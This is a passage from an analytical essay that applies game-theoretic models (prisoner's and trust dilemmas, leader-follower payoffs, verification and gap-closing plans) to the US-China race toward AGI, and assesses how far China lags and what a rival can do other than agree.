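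That conclusion depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If a second racer added more than 16 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. A second racer might well add to the cost, since the leader in the 2013 model takes fewer precautions when its rival is close behind.

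### What happens while AGI is still years away

Abraham and colleagues then spread the race over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI. In that case both countries earn an interim return from ordinary AI progress, which is C for each if both hold back and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to stick with one pace until AGI arrives, holding back is stable when

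((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the numbers above and c = 10, the second bracket on the left comes to 6. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn at least 6 more per round from joint restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is only 10 percent, it has to earn about 0.7 more. A government that thinks AGI is imminent therefore needs a much larger gain from joint restraint to agree to it.

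Holding back may not earn more than moving faster. A company that moves faster usually has better products to sell, so F may well be larger than C. If it is, restraint is unstable in the prisoner's dilemma version however long the timeline, at least while neither country can react to the other.

If the two countries can react to each other, each can promise to hold back until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. When AGI is far enough away, this threat works as long as both countries do better by holding back together than by accelerating together. This condition seems easier to meet, because two countries that spend heavily on speed may largely cancel out each other's gains. But the threat only works if each country can tell when the other accelerates.

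The model also assumes that the two countries agree about how dangerous haste is. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 20, the less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then has to follow. So China and the United States will both hold back only if each is frightened and knows that the other is too.

Some analysts doubt that haste is harmful. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If that benefit outweighed all the dangers, c would be negative and both countries would be right to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, and anyone who takes loss of control seriously will probably agree.

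A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches mostly gloomier conclusions. Root starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons that AGI breakthroughs might produce, repeated rounds of play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

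The two RAND papers disagree about repeated play, which can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes competition fiercer in Root's. So although Washington and Beijing will have to keep dealing with each other, that alone is not much reason for optimism. Both papers do find that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should already believe in such a danger. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. But an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Rivals would have a strong reason to attack before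 the AI was finished. Whoever controlled the AI could also overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

If all that is true, each state would rather have nobody build superintelligence than build it alone, and will race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in a trust dilemma. (Their printed payoff table does not quite fit this. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. With the order reversed, it is a trust dilemma in which each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.)

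They also describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival does race. The American government is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control or dominate the United States. It considers both outcomes as bad as losing control of its own. Since 10 is less than 20, it builds. But a shared plan could change the 20 percent. If inspections brought it below 10 percent, the same government would hold back.

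The argument assumes that states want security more than power. A government that cares only about survival gains little from winning the race except knowing that nobody else has won, but one that wants to dominate the world gains much more and may accept a good deal of danger to win.

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models this trade-off with numerical payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and losing control is equally bad for both. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table below uses this model with winning worth 10 and losing to the rival worth −10. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for a side to do at least as well by holding back as by building.

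| Chance of losing control | Payoff if control is lost | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −90 | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| 20% | −90 | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Trust dilemma | 44% |
| 5% | −300 | 0 | −5.5 | −15 | −24.5 | Trust dilemma | 63% |

In the top row, a side that expects its rival to hold back still gains by racing, since 5 is better than 0. If the chance of losing control rises to 20 percent, that 5 becomes −10, and the side does better by holding back too. Making the disaster worse has the same effect, even if its probability stays at 5 percent.

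If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of losing control reaches 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10 percent or more, so by their own figures an agreement could make sense for both sides. But they are company heads, and a treaty would need governments to share their view.

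The shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma is less dramatic than it sounds. At an 11 percent chance of losing control, the rivals are technically in a trust dilemma, but each needs to be about 90 percent confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself makes sense. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent, the confidence needed falls to 44 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification does not have to be perfect, because each side can tolerate more doubt as the risk rises, but inspections still need to be very good when the risk is moderate.

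The essay also argues, correctly, that the fear of losing to a rival can never turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to worry about losing. But fear of losing does raise the trust a side needs. If losing to the rival is worth −30 instead of −10, the trust required in the middle row rises from 44 percent to 62 percent. An American president who sees Chinese victory as the end of freedom is in the same game as one who sees it as a setback, but will demand much better evidence that China is complying.

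If the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing and the danger is small enough, both sides would rather race than both pause, so neither would agree to a plan to stop. A reader of the essay suggested that individual leaders might think this way, because an early superintelligence could keep them from dying of old age.

### Which numbers matter in the trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, by changing a payoff table in the steps described earlier. The top row below is their final version, and each other row returns one entry to its original value.

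| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Racing alone back to 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Mutual race back to 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Joint restraint back to 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The trust dilemma requires joint restraint to have a high value, but someone can accept it and still think that winning would bring a decisive advantage, or that a mutual race is not so dangerous. In the bottom row, if the rival holds back, a side gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If the rival races, the side does better by racing too, so even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. The paper presents the same four payoffs as an intermediate step and concludes that racing is no longer dominant. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is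 still never worse than holding back.

So the conclusion depends mostly on the payoff of 5 for joint restraint, and the argument for that number is rather thin. It relies on the benefits of cooperation, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely governments are to achieve them. If joint restraint means an uneasy pause with little trust on either side, a payoff of 3 may be more accurate.

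This model counts the danger only in the payoff for a mutual race, but a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Counting that risk would reach the same result more directly, because it would bring the payoff for racing alone below 3 and make joint restraint stable without any extra benefits from cooperation. The August 2026 essay counts the danger in both cases, which makes its argument stronger.

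There is good reason to think that racing itself makes loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it. They therefore learn less about safety at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one.

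The paper leaves open what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Its final table suggests racing too, since 1 is better than 0, but a footnote adds that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a mutual race could be worth less than 0, and each side should hold back whatever the other does. This would make a shared plan almost unnecessary. It requires that a second racer makes disaster considerably more likely, which is the same condition that would change the result in Abraham and colleagues' model. (Roussel and colleagues, who allow for unequal rivals, also find that racing is not always the dominant strategy, as *The Selfish Moratorium* explains.)

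### If the race has already started

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. He argued that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind permanently. In a tight race, he argued, each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and head for superintelligence, and would expect the other to be tempted too, so arms control would be very unstable when it mattered most.

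Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, adds that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but people who worry about AI think that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. If one side builds it secretly and keeps control of it, the other cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence would work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50 percent. In the essay's model, that figure is right only if victory would be at least as good as disaster would be bad, and most people would think the harm of disaster is greater than the benefit of victory. Ash's point about secrecy is harder to answer, because it concerns how far each side can trust the other.

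*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument for racing. Tan considers two rivals who are already close to AGI and must decide whether to deploy it first. The leader pays for its investment and gets the value of the technology if it is safe, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the technology is not safe, both suffer the same ruin.

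Suppose the technology is worth 10 and has an even chance of being safe, ruin is a loss of 10, and the investment costs 1. The leader expects 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, and the follower expects −5. Each would rather lead, although leading has a negative payoff. If ruin is a loss of 100, the leader expects −46 and the follower −50, so leading is still better by 4. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the potential disaster gets worse. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the idea to Washington and Beijing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect among companies, which race for AGI once its market is large enough, even though its expected value to them is negative.

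In both Tan's model and that of Abraham and colleagues, the shared danger stops mattering once the rival has accelerated, though Tan presents the two as a contrast. Abraham and colleagues allow each country to expect restraint from the other, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. If neither side deployed in the example above, both would get 0, which is better than −1, but neither can bring that about alone.

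This makes timing important. While each side can still believe the other will hold back, an agreement mainly needs inspections to support that belief. Once that belief is gone, rivals have to stop at the same time, and each must be able to see that the other has stopped. Aschenbrenner's warning about breakout applies most strongly to the final months before superintelligence, when a few weeks of undetected cheating could decide the outcome. It applies less to a plan that both sides adopt years earlier, when there is still time to respond to a violation.

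Greater danger can encourage racing if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse the ruin would be. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Shared safety standards could weaken this incentive, provided each developer believed the others were meeting them.

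Another remedy is to share the benefits. In the example with a ruin cost of 10, promising the follower 40 percent of them would give both sides a payoff of −3, so neither would gain by deploying first. But 40 percent is a lot for a leader to promise if it expects to win anyway.

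## How does being behind change what a rival wants?

The United States and China are not equals in AI, but many of the payoff tables above treat the rivals as equals, so whatever is sensible for one is sensible for the other. Roussel and colleagues instead model a race between a leader and a follower, in which the leader can decide to hold back because of the danger of losing control well before the follower does.

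### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Two states each choose once, at the same time, to race to superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities determine what they get:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
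- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whoever built the AI. At C = 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how much luck matters. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about as bad as losing control. The guess is reasonable, but the results are sensitive to it.

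If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses gives up 0.15 of safety and gains the equivalent of 0.15 of capability.

Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the gap is 0.2. If both pause, the leader wins 88 percent of the time and the follower 12 percent. If only the follower races, the gap effectively shrinks to 0.05, and the follower's chance of winning rises to 38 percent. Its AI is safe in 85 percent of those cases, so racing raises its chance of a safe win by 20 percentage points, to 32 percent, but adds a 5.7 percent chance of causing a disaster. The follower is better off racing unless a disaster is more than 3.56 times as bad as a safe win is good.

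The leader has less to gain from racing than the follower does. If the follower pauses, racing lowers the leader's chance of a safe win from 88 to 83 percent. If the follower races, racing too raises the leader's chance of a safe win by 12.6 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of disaster by 9.3 points. When C is above 1.35, the leader does better by pausing even if the follower races.

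The general formulas use B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures the boost from racing alone. The leader pauses alongside a pausing follower when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it pauses against a racing follower when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For the follower, P replaces (1 − P) in both formulas. With the numbers above, the four thresholds are as follows.

| A state pauses when C is at least | Gap of 0.2 | No gap |
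|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 0 (it always pauses) | 1.59 |
| Leader, if the follower races | 1.35 | 8.86 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 3.56 | 1.59 |
| Follower, if the leader races | 16.38 | 8.86 |

At C = 2 and a gap of 0.2, the payoffs look like this, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
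| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader pauses and the follower races, because each does better that way whatever the other does.

Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion and name three others. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in the trust dilemma above. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause. With a gap of 0.2, the two states move from Preemption to Subversion when fear reaches C = 1.35, then to Safe Harmony at C = 3.56, without ever facing a trust dilemma. If they are level, they move from Preemption to Trust at C = 1.59, then to Safe Harmony at C = 8.86. The trust dilemma exists only while the gap is smaller than about 0.13, so Katzke and Futerman's case for a trust dilemma fits close rivals better than distant ones, at least with these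 numbers.

The payoffs for the milder disaster in the August 2026 essay discussed above correspond to C = 4, just enough for the follower to pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public have come to see loss of control as a worse outcome since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the founding of AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Most of this evidence comes from the leader's side, but the follower has the higher threshold. Growing alarm in the United States and Britain could therefore bring about Subversion without making a joint pause more likely.

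### How much depends on the settings

The follower's threshold of 3.56 falls if the follower has less to lose by coming second, or if luck matters more. It also falls if racing is more dangerous, but then the leader's threshold rises.

| Change to the example (gap of 0.2) | Leader pauses against a racer | Follower joins a pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 3.56 |
| W = 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.65 | 2.19 |
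| σ = 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| 30 percent risk from racing instead of 15 | 4.31 | 1.79 |

In the last row, the follower is more willing to pause because winning by racing is more likely to end in disaster. The leader is less willing to pause alone because in the model a more reckless rival is also faster. At C = 2 they are now in a trust dilemma, where inspections could be enough. Whether the leader is cautious and the follower reckless therefore depends on how much speed a state can gain by taking risks, which nobody has measured well.

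There is only a little experimental evidence that people who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

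The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe move, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that being behind made them slightly less likely to make another. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control would hurt both sides.

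Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, use a separate model and reach a more qualified view of followers. In their model, a follower uses a risky technology while still behind only if it is fairly capable and the race is very hostile. Hostility is also dangerous in Roussel and colleagues' model, but that model measures only the gap between leader and follower, with no separate measure of the follower's capability. The wider the gap, the more fear the follower needs before it will join a pause, because it is less likely to win a careful race.

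### Why the follower might refuse a pause

"Pausing" is a misleading term in Roussel and colleagues' model. Even if both states pause, one of them always builds superintelligence, with full precautions. (Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ measures luck.) A joint pause is therefore closer to the common safety standards described at the beginning than to a halt. Under those standards, the follower in the example still has an 88 percent chance of losing. A real halt would keep it from losing for as long as the halt lasted, so the model may understate how much a follower would want one.

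A joint pause also leaves both states better off than a mutual race at every setting, because it removes the danger without changing either state's chance of winning. If both would otherwise race, the temptation to cheat is the only obstacle to a joint pause. At C = 1, for instance, both race if there is no agreement, and the leader expects 0.60 and the follower −0.05. An enforced joint pause would give them 0.88 and 0.12, so both should sign.

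But at C = 2 the follower should refuse. The leader is now afraid enough to pause on its own, so the follower expects 0.21 from racing while the leader pauses. An enforced joint pause would reduce that to 0.12. Being visibly afraid of its own technology also weakens the leader's bargaining power. The leader could threaten to race unless the follower signs, but the follower has no reason to believe the threat, because racing would leave the leader worse off.

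This affects the order in which governments should act. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In the example, that would give the follower what it wants before it has promised anything. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If a follower that raced alone got only half the boost allowed in the model, the threshold at which it would join a pause would fall from 3.56 to 2.10. That is a large drop, but at C = 2 the follower would still narrowly decline to join. A follower also has less to copy as it catches up, so this effect would weaken.

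### Freezing the gap or closing it

Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, thinks the side that is behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the side in front. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower is harder to persuade because the deal is a joint pause, which leaves the gap as it was, and the follower will probably still lose. Plan A would close the gap. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that one of its principles is to let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier. Developers would publish how they train their models, and the plan would forbid rapid intelligence explosions, so the leader could not use its own AI to pull away. Astral Codex Ten adds that the resulting AIs would be available to everyone in the world.

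Kokotajlo's follower expects that without a deal the leader will keep racing and win, while in Subversion the leader is already holding back without one.

Roussel and colleagues do not model a treaty that changes the gap, but their formulas give the payoffs at any gap. The next table uses the same settings as before (W = 1, σ = 0.1).

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, C = 1 (both race) | 0.60 | −0.05 |
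| No plan, C = 2 (only the follower races) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Joint pause, gap stays at 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Joint pause, gap shrinks to 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Joint pause, no gap | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At C = 1, the follower would sign any of the three joint pauses, but the leader would accept only the one that keeps its lead. At C = 2, the follower rejects the pause that keeps the leader's lead, and both states prefer a gap of 0.03 to having no plan. So being behind makes a state more eager for a deal if the leader would otherwise race, and more eager to catch up whether or not the leader would race.

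With C = 2, the follower gains by signing once the plan brings the gap below about 0.13, but it would still be tempted to cheat unless the gap fell to about 0.03. In this example, better verification and enforcement would therefore let the leader give up less of its lead. A leader that dislikes letting its rival catch up thus has a strong reason to pay for good inspections.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the political version of this point. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. In the example, Friedman's objection is right at C = 1, where no version that closes most of the gap is good enough for the leader. At C = 2 there are terms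 that suit both. Whether the objection holds thus depends on how afraid the American government is, and on whether it expects to win if it refuses. (How the two sides might divide the gains is a matter for the terms of the plan.)

A leader that lets its rival catch up also takes a risk that the table leaves out. If the plan collapses when the two are level, both may start racing, and at C = 2 each would then expect only 0.125, whereas the leader could have expected 0.51 without any plan. Plan A is meant to reduce this risk by making progress reversible. Kokotajlo proposes that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if it breaks down, and suggests giving each side kill switches for the other's data centres, or building American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. That might return both sides to roughly the compute they started with, but the follower would keep what it had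 learned from years of published research, so the leader couldn't get its whole lead back.

Fudenberg and Koh give a reason why a leader might accept this risk. In their model, the gap between two firms changes as they develop at different speeds. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the more capable firm does not get ahead of it. In the equilibrium they call pacing, a follower always develops at full speed until it catches up. At some point the leader slows down and waits for it, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows.

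In one of their examples, the leader's capability starts at 0.2, level with safety research, and the follower's starts at 0.1. Safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms race, the leader can expect a total value of 0.345 for each unit of profit it earns at the start. By their formulas, that rises to about 0.370 if the leader slows down and the follower stops racing once it catches up. If the leader slows down and the follower never stops, both firms race after drawing level and the leader gets 0.340. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile for the leader if it is more than about 17 percent confident that the follower will stop.

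The figure is low partly because the model generously assumes that only the most capable system creates danger, so a follower can hurry to catch up without harming anyone. If a hasty follower could cause a disaster from behind, the leader would lose more by waiting for it. The leader doesn't wait at all if safety research is far behind. It races forever, because a pause long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime. Safety research being far behind may be the more realistic starting point, given that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks no lab has solved enough of the safety problem.

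A smaller gap between leader and follower can make agreement harder. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A follower that has nearly caught up has less reason to accept, because the leader has less to offer it.

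### When a state misjudges its position

All of this assumes that each state knows whether it is ahead and by how much. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask what happens when it does not. They add luck to the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

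e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m sets how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. As m grows, a small advantage matters more, and at very high values the model becomes the same as the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins. Openness about capability has two opposite effects. A state that sees it is too far behind to catch up can stop taking risks, but two states that see they are close will both cut safety to get ahead. In a decisive race the second effect is stronger, so openness makes disaster more likely. When luck matters more, openness makes the race safer, because states that find they are close gain less by cutting safety and quickly become more careful.

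In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where rivals are very hostile, the switch comes at a decisiveness (m) of 6. Roussel and colleagues' σ plays the same role as 1/m, so their σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to decisiveness values of 10 and 5. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a moderate change in how much luck matters could decide whether publishing the gap helps or harms.

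This qualifies the warning in the 2013 model about opening laboratories to rivals. Openness may be safest early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and they spent heavily to build one first.

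The race to build intercontinental missiles shows that a country in the lead can act as if it were behind. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet leaders were bluffing in the hope that the Americans would give up a race they could not win, but the bluff gave the United States a reason to build faster even though it was already ahead.

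They sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and by whether the rivals knew it:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals hide their capabilities | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race |
| Rivals know each other's capabilities | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and got help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was a close second, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, made the American satellite programme urgent. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the researchers chose them to fit. South Africa fits least well, because it was not in a close race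 with anyone. The secrecy of its nuclear programme mostly kept other countries from reacting at all.

A bluff like Khrushchev's could also spoil negotiations over AI. A follower that wants the leader to let it catch up has a reason to look stronger than it is, so that the leader expects to lose its lead soon anyway. A leader that wants restrictions on its rival has a reason to make its lead look small and fragile. Public statements about the gap are therefore poor evidence of what either government believes.

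### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. On the same index, the best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, which suggests that the Chinese lag has recently been near the short end of its range.

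Other measures make the gap look even smaller. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and describes the two countries as close to parity. This is compatible with a gap of several months, because a few percentage points can represent half a year of progress if the best models all score well on a test.

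Even a gap in months depends on how one counts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. China is nine months behind the January model and three months behind the July one. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores, which reaches 145 in April and gives a gap of six months. All of these methods compare released models, so they miss any more capable systems that developers haven't released.

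Chinese labs appear to be further behind in compute than in model intelligence. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, cited earlier on the democracies' lead in compute, describes their models as not far behind in intelligence. Anthropic competes with those labs and supports the export controls that limit their chips, so it has an interest in how people see both gaps. If its description is right, whether China is falling behind depends on which gap matters more from now on. As long as Chinese developers can learn quickly from American models, they may stay only a few months behind. But if AI systems take over most research, as they do in DeepCent's case, the country with more chips could pull further ahead.

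These figures are hard to put into Roussel and colleagues' model. Their gap of 0.2 means the leader wins a careful race 88 percent of the time, and nobody knows whether seven months is enough for that. It might be more than enough if AI research suddenly speeds up, but mean very little if progress is slow or a rival can easily copy the winner.

China's government may not think being a few months behind matters. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that top Chinese models lag by several months or more, but that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and the security agencies also want military uses. A government with those aims can do well with a model that is half a year old. It may also believe it is ahead in the areas it cares about, such as putting AI into factories.

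Kokotajlo accepts that this would seriously weaken his argument. If China catches up, or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, it has less reason to want a deal. But he also says that if China is catching up, the United States has more reason to want one. The model's results support this second point. At C = 1, the leader expects 0.60 from a mutual race when it is 0.2 ahead, but only about 0.28 when the two are level. A joint pause with no gap is worth 0.50 to each side, which is less than the leader expects from racing while ahead but much more than it expects from racing when level.

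In the model, a China that is relaxed about coming second would also be easier to persuade to pause, because its low W means that winning is not worth much risk. At W = 0.3 and a gap of 0.2, the follower would pause alongside the leader once C was above about 0.37. But such a government would have no reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, a burden that the model leaves out. It might readily agree to common safety standards or a hotline but reject Plan A, which requires much more and offers protection from a defeat it does not expect.

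## What could the rival do instead of agreeing?

A follower will sign a plan only if it expects more from signing than from its outside option, the best result it can get by refusing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower's only alternative to pausing is racing.

A real follower can also copy the leader, steal from it, stall in talks, sabotage it or threaten war. Anything that improves the follower's prospects without a deal increases what the leader must offer to get one. Sabotage and threats also worsen the leader's own prospects without a deal, so they may persuade the leader to offer that much.

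### Racing on, or following cheaply

A follower can keep racing without anyone's consent. Miles Brundage argues in the Perry World House essays that companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow from faulty products to catastrophic security failures. China's main obstacle is its shortage of chips. According to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, more influential people in China than in America doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese labs may therefore bet on designs that need less compute. They could fall far behind if that bet fails, but a government that expects it to succeed has little reason to accept limits now.

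A rival could let the other side develop AGI first and then copy its research, which can take fewer resources than racing. Karl Mueller, another of the Perry World House essayists, thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private lab had built. Attacking American labs would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy research China hopes to copy.

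Any follower can copy some of the leader's work. It can read published methods and train its own models on the answers of the leader's models, which is called distillation. The leader can make distillation harder but can't prevent it while selling access to its models, and those sales pay for its research. A follower can also save money through its own ideas. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent considerably less on its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American developers spent on frontier models. DeepSeek credited much of the saving to better algorithms, according to Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

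The follower can also give its models away. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts see long-term advantages in open models, even less powerful ones, because users around the world come to depend on them. Open release lowers the prices the leader can charge. It also complicates any later agreement, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

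Following works only while the gap stays manageable. Delaney thinks a slow takeoff might never give the leader a large lead, especially if China could still steal models well into an intelligence explosion (the runaway progress that might occur once AIs do the research). But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that automates its AI research could leap from a lead of months to superintelligence. So the rival may see following as a good alternative to a deal until shortly before it stops working. By then the leader may be too close to winning to want to negotiate.

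### Stealing the leader's work

Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Arnold agrees that American labs are the easier target. Their security is lax, while China's government can watch its citizens closely and has strong ties to its leading firms.

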